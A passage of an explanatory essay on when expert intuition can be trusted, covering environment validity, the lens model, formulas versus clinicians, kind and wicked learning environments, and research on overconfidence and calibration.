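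Kahneman and Klein use "validity" for both the stability of a relationship and its strength, and they don't always separate the two. A stable relationship can still be weak. They call poker highly valid because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances, but they call predicting loan defaults a low-validity task because few borrowers default, even though the signs of a bad loan might be quite stable. Past experience still applies only if the relationship is stable, and the relationship's strength determines how accurate anyone can be about a single case and how many cases it takes to learn.

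### Shanteau's two lists

Kahneman and Klein do not claim to have discovered these conditions. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already tried to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied judgment found that experts made serious errors, while cognitive scientists found them better than novices in nearly every way. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied. The first had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second people such as physicists, whose problems do not change while they think. He argued that competence depends on having a suitable task, which researchers had neglected, as well as on knowledge, personality, cognitive skills and good strategies.

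His review sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed in them, and then looked for features of the work that went with good or poor performance:

| | Experts perform well | Experts perform poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
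| Object of judgment | Things | Behaviour |
| Stimuli (what the expert examines) | Static | Changing |
| Agreement among experts about the stimuli | Yes | No |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Errors | Some expected | Few expected |
| Tasks | Repetitive | Unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective analysis available | Subjective only |
| Breaking the problem into parts | Possible | Not possible |
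| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

(Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they do some of their tasks well and others badly.)

Three of these features match Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Predictability corresponds to validity, and repetition and feedback give people a chance to learn. The other features add something, but perhaps less than it seems. Judging things may be easier than judging behaviour mainly because behaviour is less predictable. People can change their minds or react to the person judging them, which a sample of grain can't do. Static stimuli let an expert look twice and let a colleague check the same evidence, but they can't be essential, since test pilots are on the list of experts who perform well.

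Decomposable problems are probably the most useful addition. An accountant who can check each entry separately can tell which part of her judgment was wrong, whereas an admissions officer who learns that a student dropped out may not know which part of the application he misread. Objective analysis helps in the same way. Decision aids may improve an expert's results without improving her intuition. They may also be a consequence of success, because people can build a good aid only for a task they already understand fairly well. An occupation could therefore move from the right-hand column to the left as its tools and records improve.

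The lists can't show which features matter most, because they contain only 21 occupations, counting the three that appear on both, and the ten features tend to occur together. Grain inspectors, for example, have static stimuli, repetitive work and predictable problems, so we can't tell which of these explains their success.

### Measuring validity

"High" and "low" validity are vague terms, but for many tasks researchers can quantify validity using the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) explains the mathematics.

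Suppose a doctor reads three test results for each of 200 patients and estimates how ill each patient will become. Researchers wait and record how ill the patients actually become. They then fit two formulas, each of which gives every test a weight and adds up the weighted results. The first formula predicts the actual illness from the tests, and the second predicts the doctor's estimates from the same tests. Her accuracy, meaning the correlation between her estimates and what happened, can then be split up:

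accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Each symbol is a correlation, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

- **Re** compares the first formula's predictions with the actual outcomes. It measures how well the cues predict the outcome, so it is a measure of the environment's validity.
- **Rs** compares the second formula's predictions with the doctor's actual estimates. It is high if she weighs the tests in the same way every time.
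- **G** compares the predictions of the two formulas with each other. It is high if she gives the tests the weights they deserve.
- **C** compares what the two formulas leave unexplained. If she also notices the patient's colour, which the researchers did not record, and colour really matters, C will be positive. It is often close to zero, and then the whole second term disappears.

Suppose an expert weighs the cues almost perfectly (G = 0.95) and very consistently (Rs = 0.9), with C at zero. In an environment where Re is 0.9, her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. Where Re is 0.3, it is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. Her skill is the same in both, but someone who saw only her results would call her an expert in the first environment and a failure in the second. Even a perfect judge could not score above 0.3 in the second environment without using a cue that the formula lacks.

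Weather forecasters predict several things, so their accuracy can be compared across tasks. Stewart and colleagues (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another, and accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. A task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts would be. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters do less well with hail. How far to trust a weather forecast therefore depends more on what it predicts than on who made it.

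The forecasters did about as well as a linear regression formula and better than the forecasting model then in routine use. Stewart and colleagues attribute the high accuracy partly to computer guidance. The study is good evidence that a task's predictability limits experts' accuracy, but weaker evidence about how much of the forecasters' accuracy came from intuition.

### Evidence from 259 tasks

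Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, accuracy was 0.55, G was 0.81, Re was 0.79 and Rs was 0.80. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.)

These averages are respectable, but the details don't fit neatly with a simple reading of the two conditions. People weighed the cues about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. Across all the tasks, predictability (Re) had a correlation of only 0.40 with accuracy, compared with 0.77 for how well people weighed the cues (G) and 0.52 for how consistent they were (Rs). Predictability limits how accurate people can be, but how close they came to that limit depended on other things. Most of the tasks were also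 fairly predictable, which probably made predictability look less important than it is. In 45 tasks outside the laboratory, however, people were less consistent when the environment was less predictable, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

Experts did not do better than novices. Experts' average accuracy was 0.49 across 27 tasks and novices' was 0.56 across 200 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups mostly did different tasks, and the experts' tasks were less predictable, which weakens the comparison. Experts had a much higher C (0.17 against 0.03), so they were apparently using information that the researchers' formulas left out. After adjusting for these differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighing the cues.

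Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved with practice, typically over about 100 trials, but found no evidence that telling them the outcome of each case helped. Information about the task did help, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome. Yet Kahneman and Klein's second condition seems to call for feedback about outcomes.

One explanation is that outcomes in an uncertain task are hard to interpret. A learner who predicts a high value and sees a low one can't tell whether she gave a cue too much weight or was just unlucky. Earlier studies had found that outcomes help in simple tasks with about two cues. A hundred trials is also very little compared with a career. And a chess player learns more than the result of her game, since she can go back and find the losing move. So for feedback to be "unequivocal", the expert has to be able to tell both what happened and what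 she should have done differently, which is much harder to work out in many occupations.

### Why simple formulas beat experts

The lens model also helps explain the results that first made Kahneman sceptical of experts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways to combine information about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can use the same interviews and test scores.

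Meehl's 1954 review, in which the formulas nearly always won, covered about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic success and whether offenders would offend again. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000. According to Kahneman and Klein, it compared the two methods in 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine:

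| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 |
| No difference | 65 |
| Clinicians more accurate | 8 |

The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and job turnover. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas more accurate, but only "somewhat". In nearly half of Grove's studies, clinicians did just as well as the formulas, but they rarely did better.

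Part of the reason is inconsistency, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted that clinician's own judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. The formulas contained no information that the clinicians lacked, since Goldberg had fitted them to the clinicians' judgments and not to the correct diagnoses. But a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a tired or distracted clinician may not.

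In the lens model, replacing a judge with a formula fitted to her judgments raises Rs to 1 and removes the residual term, which leaves G × Re. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this product averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Among experts, the two were almost equal (0.51 for the formulas and 0.49 for the experts). The formula is more consistent than the expert but leaves out whatever she noticed that wasn't in the data, and these two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

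Kahneman and Klein think formulas have two advantages when cues are weak. Statistical analysis of many cases can detect a weak relationship that a person would miss, and the formula then uses it every time. The lens model supports the second point only if people are less consistent in less predictable environments. If the expert in the earlier example is equally consistent in both environments, using her own formula raises her accuracy from 0.77 to 0.86 in the predictable one but only from 0.26 to 0.29 in the other. The field studies suggest, however, that people do become less consistent when the environment is less predictable. If her consistency (Rs) dropped to 0.5 in the second environment, her accuracy would fall to 0.14, half of what her formula could achieve.

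Formulas can also outperform people at the other extreme, where a task is almost perfectly predictable and people fail mainly because their attention lapses. This is one reason airports use automatic trains. Experts have their best chance of beating formulas between these extremes, especially when they can see things that nobody has written down.

Kahneman and Klein deny that this research shows that experts are inept. They say it contains no clear case of clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. In their view, people with enough experience and quick feedback will find any simple, valid cue, unless the feedback is misleading.

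### Inferring low validity from failure

An obvious objection is that this reasoning is circular. Kahneman and Klein conclude from political experts' consistent failure to beat newspaper readers at long-term forecasting that the problem lies in the environment. But if low validity explains why experts fail, and their failure is the evidence for low validity, no failure could ever count against the argument. The conditions would also be useless for judging experts whose record is unknown, which was their purpose.

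Inferring an environment's validity from its experts' record is risky, as one of Kahneman and Klein's own examples shows. They cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts and managers, who had ample opportunity to learn how to judge players but paid too much attention to appearance and too little to variables that mattered. Valid cues were available, but anyone who measured validity by the scouts' record would have concluded that talent in baseball is hard to predict.

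This case also counts against the claim that people will find valid cues if they have enough experience and good feedback. A defender could reply that the scouts' feedback was poor, since a young player may take years to prove himself. That may be true, but testing it would require finding out how long scouts waited for results and how many of their judgments they could ever check. If the only evidence of poor feedback is that the scouts were wrong, the argument is still circular, but about the second condition instead of the first.

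According to *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), most people in psychiatry had once accepted that psychiatrists and psychologists could not predict which patients would become violent. Thirty years later that was no longer the usual view, because a range of methods did predict violence with some consistency. Violence had seemed unpredictable partly because of the methods used to predict it.

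We can avoid this circularity by assessing validity without looking at experts. The most direct way is to fit a formula to past cases and test it on new ones. If it does better than chance, the cues have some validity, however well or badly experts perform. This is how we know that suicide attempts are at least slightly predictable. A formula's failure is much weaker evidence that validity is absent, since the formula may lack the right cues or combine them badly. The high C among Karelaia and Hogarth's experts suggests that this happens. Re is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of how predictable the environment is, since someone with better information might do better.

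Another way to check whether outcomes are predictable is to compare cases that look alike. If patients with the same test results do well about as often as they do badly, nobody can predict their recovery from those tests alone, though a new test might change that. Lasting success also shows that there is something to learn, as when the same poker players keep winning over many thousands of hands. A game without consistent winners may still involve skill, because the players might all be equally good.

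All of these methods are better at showing that valid cues exist than at showing that they don't. Arguing that an environment has almost no validity requires a reason why useful cues would be missing. Kahneman and Klein give a good reason for share prices, which is that any useful public information would already have moved them. This argument doesn't depend on any trader's results, so the records of Kahneman's 25 investment advisers are a separate test of it. Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to expect useful cues in burning buildings, and that argument doesn't depend on firefighters' results either.

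Kahneman and Klein say that a useful formula requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, confidence that the list of variables is adequate, and conditions that will probably not change soon. Estimating Re requires much the same. Insurers and hospitals often have the necessary data, but nobody can calculate Re for events with few precedents, so the case for or against validity has to rest on an argument about causes.

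## Environments that teach the wrong lessons

An expert has little to learn where useful cues are missing. Some environments do more harm, because people learn false lessons from them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments "wicked" in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) restate his definition in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. Feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback that connects each outcome to the judgment or action that led to it.

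Kahneman and Klein distinguish wicked environments from unpredictable ones. They think long-term political forecasts fail because history is too complex to predict, so forecasters have no regularities to find. In a wicked environment, people do find regularities, but these mislead them. Hogarth's slightly wider definition also covers environments without feedback, where people may learn nothing.

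### Where people learn and where they judge

Hogarth and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the learning setting, where a person discovers how things are related, from the target setting, where she uses that knowledge to make a prediction or a choice. Her experience is a reliable guide only if the two settings match.

Their example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. She learned how well the test works from past applicants, and now she has to judge new ones:

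| How the settings compare | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly (kind) | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | None |
| They match except for chance differences (kind) | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Some predictions are too high and others too low |
| The learning setting covers only part of the target setting (wicked) | The firm hires only people who score above 10 | She can only guess how low scorers would have performed |
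| The target setting covers only part of the learning setting (wicked) | The local university has lowered its admission standards, and top scorers no longer apply | She still expects to find outstanding candidates |
| They overlap in part, for systematic reasons (wicked) | New employees get excellent mentors, who improve their work | She credits the test with the mentors' results |
| They have nothing in common (wicked) | She judges applicants by their looks, which are unrelated to performance | Her predictions are no better than chance |

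A kind environment can still be very hard to predict. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that with enough random noise, people may predict worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. A fair roulette wheel is kind if the casino posts every result. Anyone who records enough spins will learn, correctly, that past spins do not help predict the next one.

More experience reduces the effect of noise, because good and bad luck tend to even out. *Learning Best Practices* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2020) gives an example from medicine. Doctors can avoid delays by ordering laboratory tests early in a patient's visit. The benefit is hard to notice on the job, because the outcome of a visit also depends on the doctor's other decisions and on how crowded the hospital is. Yet an earlier study cited in the paper found that experienced doctors had learned to do it. More experience does not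 help in the same way when a whole class of cases is missing. The personnel manager could hire people for thirty years without seeing how anyone with a score below 10 performs.

Two cases in the table fit the word "wicked" less well than the others. When top scorers stop applying, the test may still be accurate for everyone who does apply, so the manager may be wrong only about the group. If looks are unrelated to performance, they are a useless cue, which Kahneman and Klein would call low validity unless something in the manager's experience had made looks seem important.

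People usually assume that the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues point out that this assumption takes little effort and that a rough answer is often enough. Even someone who knows that cases are missing from their experience may have no good way to correct for them.

### Judgments that create their own evidence

Hogarth introduced wicked environments with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a doctor at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was known for recognizing typhoid fever very early. The doctor felt patients' tongues for signs of the disease, and whenever he predicted typhoid he was right. But he did not wash his hands between patients, and Thomas concluded that he was spreading typhoid himself, more effectively than Typhoid Mary, a cook who infected the households she worked for.

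This doctor had plenty of practice and clear outcomes, and his predictions had a stable relationship with the disease. Someone who checked only for regular outcomes and good feedback would have trusted him, so it also matters what produced the outcomes.

One detail of the story is puzzling. If the doctor had felt every tongue on the ward, some patients he thought healthy should have caught typhoid too, and he should have noticed his mistakes. Kahneman and Klein tell the story slightly differently. In their version, he already suspected certain patients and felt their tongues to confirm his suspicion. He would then have infected mainly the patients he suspected, which explains why he never noticed. Comparing them with patients he had not touched would only have strengthened his belief, because the patients he touched really did get typhoid more often. Washing his hands would have been a much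 better test. (Thomas published the story in 1983, long after the events, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.)

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and so gives them better service. If better service leads to bigger tips, his predictions will come true even if he can't tell who tips well.

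Here are some invented tips that show why he can't tell. In the first column of figures, his judgment is worthless and tips depend only on service. In the second, his judgment is accurate:

| Customer and service | Tip if his judgment is worthless | Tip if his judgment is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to tip well, good service | $18 | $18 |
| Expected to tip badly, poor service | $10 | $10 |
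| Expected to tip well, poor service | $10 | $12 |
| Expected to tip badly, good service | $18 | $10 |

The waiter normally sees only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. To test whether he can judge customers, he has to give poor service to some people he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgment is worthless, he still gets $28 from one table of each kind. If it is accurate, he gets only $22. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would necessarily choose to run such an experiment even if they understood the problem.

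### How feedback goes wrong

Sometimes feedback is missing. Hogarth, quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, describes emergency-room doctors, who rarely learn what happened to their patients. People with minor problems go home and see their own doctors, while seriously ill patients move to another ward. An emergency doctor could therefore make the same mistake for years.

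By the time delayed feedback arrives, an expert may have forgotten what she expected and why, and many other things may have affected the result. Delay can also mislead her if she sees only the early effects. For example, if a treatment makes a patient feel better for only an hour, a doctor who never sees him again will think it worked.

Selected feedback is accurate about the cases it covers, but those cases are unrepresentative. Hogarth and colleagues give several examples. Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so people may overestimate a new company's chance of success. Fund companies drop their worst funds, which makes the past returns of the remaining ones look too good. Managers notice when an employee falls short but seldom find out how much more a successful employee could have done. Selected feedback can also make people more confident in a poor judgment.

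People may unintentionally limit the feedback they get by giving up on something too early. Suppose 100 managers each try a new process that works half the time. About 50 will see it fail on the first attempt. If those managers abandon it, they will never learn that they were unlucky, while the others will keep using it and discover that it works about half the time. The managers' overall opinion of the process will then be too pessimistic, even though each of them has honestly reported what happened. Researchers call this the "hot stove" effect.

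Feedback is self-produced when a person's own actions change the outcomes, as the waiter's service changes his tips. A complete record would correct a manager who had seen only successful companies. But the waiter could write down every tip he ever received and still be wrong, because he never served customers in a way that would let him separate their generosity from the effect of his service.

### Whether whole domains are wicked

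People often apply Hogarth's terms to whole fields of work. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post for teachers, gives weather forecasting as an example of a kind "domain". But forecasters predict temperature better than hail, so even in a kind domain, accuracy depends on what people are trying to predict.

Learning also depends on what each person gets to see. If two emergency doctors treat the same kinds of patients, but only one phones the wards every week to ask how her patients are doing, only she can learn from the results. Commoncog, a business publication, argues that Hogarth was mainly describing these learning conditions, and that people can often change them.

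In the two-settings account, the same experience can be kind for one judgment and wicked for another. The personnel manager's experience may be a good guide to applicants like those she has hired but a bad guide to the kind she has always rejected. "Wicked" therefore describes how a person's experience relates to a particular judgment. Calling a whole domain wicked is shorthand, and is reasonable only when nearly everyone in it faces the same mismatch.

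Commoncog also objects that people confuse wicked domains with ill-structured ones. In an ill-structured domain, cases that share a name can look very different. Two heart attacks may have different symptoms, and two companies may have a "competitive advantage" for unrelated reasons. General rules are less useful there than in algebra, where the same method solves every quadratic equation. According to cognitive flexibility theory, an account of learning that grew out of medical training, experts in such domains compare a new case with parts of many earlier ones. They should therefore study many varied cases rather than try to reduce them to a few principles.

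An ill-structured domain can still provide good feedback. Every feature a software engineer builds is different, but she can write down how long she expects each one to take and compare her estimate with the actual time. On the other hand, a student whose algebra textbook has a faulty answer key is in a wicked environment, even though algebra is highly structured.

The distinction is sound, but Commoncog offers no measurements showing that people who study varied cases develop accurate intuition. The cases also need to be representative. A business student might read about fifty very different companies and still learn the wrong lessons if all fifty were successful.

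Commoncog suggests that investors can improve their learning conditions by keeping decision journals and studying past cases. Even if share prices are as unpredictable as Kahneman and Klein believe, a careful journal could show an investor that her stock picks are no better than chance, which would keep her from mistaking a few lucky years for skill.

### Making an environment kinder

Often the simplest improvement is to keep better records. Hogarth advises people to ask whether they really know their own track record, how quick and clear their feedback was, and whether luck or their own actions affected the results. Commoncog builds on these questions by advising people to decide in advance what would count as success, write down each decision when they make it, and review it once the outcome is known. Hospitals could send emergency doctors their patients' results and give the doctors time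 to review them.

The records need to include failures and rejected cases, because a history of only successes is selected feedback, however detailed it is. Following up every case may be impractical, but a sample is often enough. Didau, who writes about education, suggests that teachers could check how a selection of pupils do after leaving the class. The sample should be random, because pupils who come back to visit their old teacher are probably not typical.

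When people's actions affect the outcome they are predicting, they need to vary those actions independently of their predictions. The waiter could toss a coin to decide who gets his best service. The personnel manager could hire a few low scorers at random and assign mentors by lottery. But Einhorn and Hogarth cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's observation that experiments are the most powerful way to learn but the least feasible, while unaided intuition is the weakest and the easiest. Few employers will hire people they expect to fail, and in medicine such an experiment might be unethical.

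Simulation lets people gain experience without those costs. In a 2011 study, Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch the outcomes of a chance process one after another. People typically get the problems they used wrong, but after the simulated experience participants judged the probabilities quite accurately and were confident in their answers. Other researchers have used simulations to help people make financial decisions and understand climate change. Hogarth and Soyer could create a kind environment because they knew the true probabilities. But if a simulation's designer is wrong about how the world works, people will learn the designer's mistakes, probably quickly.

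The software engineer Brooker (2019) argues in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* that designers can also make real systems kinder. He recalls that Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, asked the International Atomic Energy Agency how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but his question is fair. If the operators had never encountered the reactor's dangerous behaviour and nobody had told them about it, even perfect learning from experience would not have prepared them for it.

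Brooker concludes that designers should remove as many such traps as they can, though he doesn't think they can remove them all. A large system has so many possible states that nobody will ever see most of them. In computer security, attackers also have good reason to make defenders' past experience misleading.

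## Why confidence does not show accuracy

People can feel as sure of a false lesson as of a true one. The doctor in the typhoid case had an excellent record of predicting the disease because he was spreading it with his own hands. Kahneman learned early in his career that an expert's confidence isn't enough to establish skill, which is why it's necessary to examine the expert's environment and feedback.

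### The officer candidates

In 1955 Kahneman served in an Israeli army research unit, where his duties included assessing candidates for officer training by interviewing them and watching them in field tests. In one test, which he describes in *Don't Blink!*, eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors thought the strain revealed each man's true character.

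In a paper with Klein, Kahneman describes assessing candidates for officer school. He had a powerful sense of getting to know each candidate and was convinced he could predict how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about the candidates he assessed. He called this the illusion of validity, which means being more confident in a judgment than its accuracy justifies. It resembles an optical illusion in which one line still looks longer after you have measured both and found them equal.

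Experienced assessors also made predictions that were too extreme. Officers on the army's selection board tested and observed candidates for several days, then predicted the final grade each successful candidate would get at officer school. They knew from research that such predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the real grades. If the correlation is 0.3, a candidate who seems far above average should get a predicted grade only about 30% as far above average, because part of the good impression is probably luck. The officers should therefore have predicted very few top grades. Instead, across more than 200 cases, they predicted the two highest grades as often as the school awarded them, so many of those predictions must have been wrong.

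### Confidence in a coherent story

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) argues that people predict whatever outcome best fits their impression of a case. They feel more confident when the fit is better, and they pay little attention to how reliable the impression is.

In one experiment, students read five short sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counselor after an interview, and guessed which of nine fields each was now studying in graduate school. The experimenters told one group that students like them got about 55% of such guesses right, and told another group about 27%. On average, the first group gave their guesses a 70% chance of being right, and the second group gave theirs 56%. The warning lowered the second group's confidence, but they still rated themselves about twice as accurate as the figure they had been given. The warning also had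 no visible effect on which fields they guessed. With such weak evidence, they should have favored the most popular fields, but they did so no more than the first group.

People may also keep believing a story after it has led them to a wrong prediction. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly man with little sympathy for others. A psychologist had supposedly based it on projective tests, which interpret a person's reactions to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students thought predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time, yet more than 95% thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, a much larger field. They then learned that he was training to teach handicapped children, and had to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most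 of the others found something in it that suited his new career, such as his "deep moral sense".

A story seems more coherent when the pieces of evidence agree, but they may agree only because they repeat the same information. To test this, the two psychologists asked people to predict college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They explained that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores on one pair usually agreed while scores on the other pair were unrelated. People were more confident when they used the pair that agreed, although the unrelated pair allows better predictions. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of s with each other, the best combination of both has this correlation with grades:

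r × √(2 / (1 + s))

Suppose two tests each have a correlation of r = 0.4 with the outcome. Adding the second test to the first raises the correlation to 0.57 if the two are uncorrelated (s = 0), but only to 0.42 if the second mostly repeats the first (s = 0.8). Similarly, two witnesses who discussed the case before the trial will agree more than two who never met, but the second witness will add less information.

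This is why Kahneman and Klein warn that people are too confident in judgments based on evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy". Missing evidence can also make people overconfident. People who hear only one side of a dispute don't allow enough for what the other side might say, even when they know they haven't heard it. They do much better if someone asks them to judge how strong the other side's case is.

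### Oskamp's case file

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether people's confidence grows faster than their accuracy as they learn more about a case. He gave 32 people (eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates) the file of a real patient, a 29-year-old man, in four parts. After each part, the participants answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behavior and attitudes, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

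| Material read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brief outline of the man's situation | 26% | 33% |
| Childhood added | 23% | 39% |
| School and college years added | 28% | 46% |
| Military service and later life added | 28% | 53% |

Accuracy barely changed, but confidence rose at every stage. By the end, more than 90% of the participants were overconfident. The psychologists did not do significantly better than the students.

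Oskamp used only one patient's file, so his study can't show that reading case files is generally useless. The later parts of this file may have had little bearing on the 25 questions, but then the readers should have noticed that they were learning little that was relevant, and their confidence should have stayed near 33%.

### Strength and weight of evidence

People are sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarizes an explanation for both errors that Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed. They distinguish the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much it should count. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how credible the writer is. Griffin and Tversky found that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight.

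A coin makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose you know that a coin lands on one particular side 60% of the time, but you don't know which side, and both are equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails you have seen:

| Result | Share of heads | Odds that the coin favors heads | Probability |
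|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 59% | 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 65% | 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

Three heads in a row are weaker evidence that a coin favors heads than 11 heads out of 17, though they look more impressive. In problems of this kind, people overestimated the probability that the coin favored heads when the share of heads was extreme and the sample small, and underestimated it when the share was moderate and the sample large. Tversky thought this could reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards had found people too cautious in drawing conclusions from large samples, whereas Kahneman and Tversky had found researchers too confident in small ones.

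Tversky acknowledged that evidence in real life often can't be divided this neatly, so he and Griffin tried a more natural task. Before playing a series of games in which they had to cooperate or compete, people predicted their own choices and those of someone they had met only briefly. They were overconfident about the other person, of whom they had a clear impression but little knowledge, and slightly underconfident about themselves. Watching an officer candidate at the wall for a few minutes can likewise leave a strong impression that deserves little weight.

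### An unskilled selector with an excellent record

Confidence can come from a career of apparent success as well as from the evidence about a single case. In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a model of how people learn to trust their own judgment and keep trusting it. Their main concern was that people who act on a judgment often see only the results of the action they chose.

Imagine that 200 people apply to a firm and the selector hires 100 of them. Half of all applicants would succeed at the job without any help. The selector has no skill, so her choices are no better than the toss of a coin. The firm then trains everyone it hires, which raises their success rate to 80%:

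| Group | Would succeed without training | Would succeed with training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people she hires | 50 | 80 |
| 100 people she rejects | 50 | 80 |

Suppose 80 of a manager's 100 hires succeed, and the people she rejected would have done equally well. She sees only how her hires perform, so she concludes that she is right four times out of five. If she hires 100 people a year for 20 years, about 1,600 will succeed, and she will feel surer of her judgment than when she began.

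Another selector works at a firm that offers no training. If 70% of the people he hires succeed, although only half of all applicants would have, he has real skill but a worse record than hers. If both judge themselves by their results, he will be less confident than she is.

A selector whose hires succeed 80% of the time could get prompt, clear feedback and examine it carefully for years without finding her mistake. She might find it by comparing herself with colleagues who choose differently, since their hires would also succeed 80% of the time. But according to Einhorn and Hogarth, people find it hard to look for information that could prove them wrong, and a selector with her record has little reason to try.

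### Where confidence does track accuracy

Weather forecasters are an exception. Larrick and Feiler cite well-calibrated meteorologists, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found similar results in the 1970s when they compared several years of rain forecasts in Chicago with the actual weather. Over most of the scale, the forecast probabilities closely matched how often it rained. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rained about 30% of the time.

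A weather forecaster learns whether it rained after every forecast, including those that gave rain a low chance, whereas the selector never learns how the people she rejects would have done. The forecast also can't affect the weather. Because forecasters state a number each time, they can check whether it rains on 90% of the days they give a 90% chance. An adviser who only says she is "very confident" can't easily discover that she has been right 70% of the time.

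A well-calibrated forecaster may not know much, but will seldom give a high probability without good reason. A high probability from such a forecaster is therefore informative even when the task is hard.

Confidence is also a moderately good guide to memory. Even when people can't recall a word, they can predict with some accuracy whether they would recognize it. The relationship is weaker for clinical judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of clinicians judging mental health and other psychological questions, and found an average correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. Clinicians' confidence was therefore slightly informative overall, but revealed very little about whether any single judgment was correct.

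### Noticing an odd case and noticing a bad intuition

Kahneman and Klein partly accept the common saying that true experts know when they don't know, but they distinguish two abilities that are easy to confuse.

One sign of genuine expertise, according to Kahneman and Klein, is the ability to notice that a situation is unusual. The captain who pulled his crew out of the strangely hot, quiet house had this ability, and so do doctors who realize that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the cause. The ability depends on the same learned patterns as other skilled intuition, since only someone who knows how fires normally behave can notice that one is behaving oddly.

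Kahneman and Klein think that even experts are poor at noticing when their own intuitions have no basis, because an intuition from a crude shortcut feels just like one from long experience. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, but the students who got the puzzle wrong had no feeling that they should. They made up about half of those tested at universities such as MIT and Harvard, and up to 90% at less selective ones.

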